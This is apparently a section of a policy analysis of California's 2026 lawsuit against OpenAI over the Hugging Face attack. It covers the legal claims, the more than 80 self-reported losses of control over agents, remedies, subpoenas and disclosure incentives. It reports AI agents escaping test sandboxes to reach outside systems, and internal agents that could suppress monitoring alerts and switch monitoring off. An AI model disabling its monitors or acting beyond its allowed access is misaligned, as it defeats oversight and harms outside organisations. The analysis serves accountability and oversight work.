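The first claim in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. It alleges that OpenAI actually removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs that they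 had escaped, and broke its own internal policies.

For this claim, the state has to identify statements that were likely to mislead people and show what OpenAI was doing when it made them. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. Specific statements, such as a claim about which tests had monitors, will be the most useful to the state. OpenAI will probably argue that its more general assurances were true, or too general to be true or false.

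The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That weakness is serious, but it doesn't show that an assurance from the spring was misleading unless the weakness existed then. Internal messages from before July would be much stronger evidence. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July help the state more, since OpenAI has admitted that its staff received them and that testing continued.

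OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented, while the state calls it entirely foreseeable. They could both be right. No AI agents had done anything quite like it before, but a company that turns off safeguards to measure how well its models can hack has good reason to consider what would happen if they escape.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. California's nuisance law dates from 1872, and courts have since applied it to very different problems. In 2017, an appeals court held three companies responsible for a nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta likewise alleges that OpenAI knew the danger its models posed.

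IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the state must weigh the conduct's harm against its usefulness, and argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the risk. This seems right about unsafe testing, but OpenAI will probably describe the conduct differently. Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is a safety measure, and a developer that never did it would know less about the danger. The dispute should therefore be about whether OpenAI could have run the same tests with better isolation and monitoring, as its changes since July suggest it could have.

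The state may find it harder to show how widely the nuisance extends. The German wiki and the Australian health portal are outside California, though Reuters says the suit also accuses OpenAI of disrupting local organisations and services. If the court requires evidence of harm to a considerable number of Californians, the state will have to find more victims. The state also argues more broadly that any internet-connected computer could be at risk next time. If the court accepts such a risk as a nuisance, the precedent would apply to every developer that tests powerful agents.

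### What do the 80 incidents show?

The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's public statement called these "80 known incidents", and Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls them "reported cyber incidents". The descriptions have become more alarming with each retelling. IBTimes UK correctly cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

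An agent might count as out of control for breaking into a hospital's network, or for sending a harmless message to a website it had no permission to use. The figure of 80 therefore means little without a definition of the term and a list of the incidents. We also can't calculate a failure rate, because the state hasn't said how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures would be appalling in 1,000 tests, but in ten million they might reflect a fairly careful company that recorded every small lapse.

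Even so, the figure is more than OpenAI had told the public. OpenAI published six cases with its disclosure framework in September, and a handful of other incidents were known by then. The state got a count that no outside evaluator had published, and because the count came from OpenAI, the company could hardly dismiss it as a hostile estimate.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created its disclosure framework. Other developers have reported similar incidents, but the state's first claim is about what OpenAI told people, and a company can't defend a misleading statement by showing that its rivals have the same problem. Pusateri's argument is stronger against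 the nuisance claim, where the court may compare OpenAI's precautions with the industry's. Other developers may also face suits. TheWrap reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

### What could a court order?

The state is seeking a $2,500 penalty against each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, because the company had distributed so many misleading documents about its pelvic mesh implants. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

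The state's more important request is for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models. Reuters reports that the state wants the court to ensure that OpenAI tests and develops its models safely. An order worded that way would have the same weakness as a vague safety framework, because the two sides would return to court to argue about what "safely" meant.

After the attack, OpenAI adopted rules on monitoring and pausing tests, which already provide some of the detail a court order would need. A court could make these rules binding, require OpenAI to keep the logs, and appoint an outside monitor to examine a random sample of them. This would be close to Braithwaite's scheme, because OpenAI would have written the rules, an outsider would check compliance, and violations would have legal consequences. However, the order would bind only one company and would come only after something had gone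 wrong.

Short and Toffel's findings on air pollution suggest that regular checks by the monitor would matter as much as the order. OpenAI could also settle before trial by agreeing to such an order, but the public might then not see the state's evidence.

California has bound OpenAI to a safety procedure before. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, Bonta approved the company's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement that, among other things, requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group, has urged Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI's foundation is keeping its commitments. The minutes of the internal committee would be a good place to start, because they should show whether the committee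 knew that OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards, and what it did about the warnings in June.

### What investigators can demand

When METR and Redwood investigated the attack, they had to keep to the questions and dates they had agreed with OpenAI. State investigators don't have to accept such limits, though getting the records can take them much longer.

| Method | What the company has to do | Main weakness |
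|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Only what it has agreed to | The developer sets the scope |
| Public demand from officials | Nothing | The company can send a polite reply |
| Investigative subpoena | Hand over records and answer questions, unless it has a valid objection | If it resists, the state has to go to court |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | Hand over relevant records and let staff testify under oath | Slow, and much of the evidence may stay confidential |

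States have used all three legal and political methods against OpenAI. Fifteen states demanded transparency after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI to appear with documents, records or responses as part of an investigation into deceptive trade practices. California served an investigative subpoena at the end of September as part of its inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

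The state says OpenAI then sent it little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports the state's view that nobody knows the scale of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered the state's "detailed questions". OpenAI says it has been transparent with the attorney general and responded to his requests, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*.

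Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the subpoenas and the replies. OpenAI could have answered every request and still left out most of what the state wanted. California sued about seven weeks after announcing its subpoena, which isn't long to collect and review every record of more than 80 incidents. But listing each incident's date, the model involved and any outside systems it reached should have taken much less time, since OpenAI had already counted the incidents.

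Now that the state has sued, a judge can settle such disputes. The state can ask for the internal policies it says OpenAI broke, messages between on-call staff, and drafts of OpenAI's public statements. It can also question employees under oath, including those OpenAI never listed for outside evaluators. This evidence would let the state check whether OpenAI followed its own rules, which none of the company's four embedded assessments covers.

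OpenAI may still be able to withhold its communications with lawyers. It might argue that this protection also covers the work of CrowdStrike, which OpenAI's outside lawyers hired after the attack. Companies don't always succeed with that argument. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit.

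The state needs expertise to use its legal powers. If OpenAI handed over a million pages of agents' reasoning, Bonta's lawyers would need experts to interpret it, and many of those experts work for developers or for evaluators that depend on developers' goodwill. A judge may also keep commercially sensitive evidence sealed. The public could then learn less than it did from METR's report, even if the state learned much more than METR did.

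### Will companies disclose less if states use it against them?

California has used OpenAI's own disclosures in its case, including the count of more than 80 losses of control. Other developers may conclude that investigating themselves thoroughly gives evidence to future opponents. They might search less for incidents, write less down or be more careful about what they show visiting evaluators, since a court could order the evaluators to hand over their notes too.

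The effect depends on how likely outsiders are to find an incident that a company conceals. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $1 million in penalties and legal fees, and outsiders discover one in five concealed incidents. A developer that cares only about money will conceal the incident unless being caught would cost it more than $5 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove several violations or rely on other laws to reach that sum.

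Governments can change this calculation by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and by reducing penalties for companies that report promptly and fix the cause, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for pollution. Neither would help much while the legal definition of an incident leaves out most losses of control. California could begin by requiring developers to report every case where a model reaches an outside system without permission, even if no one is hurt.
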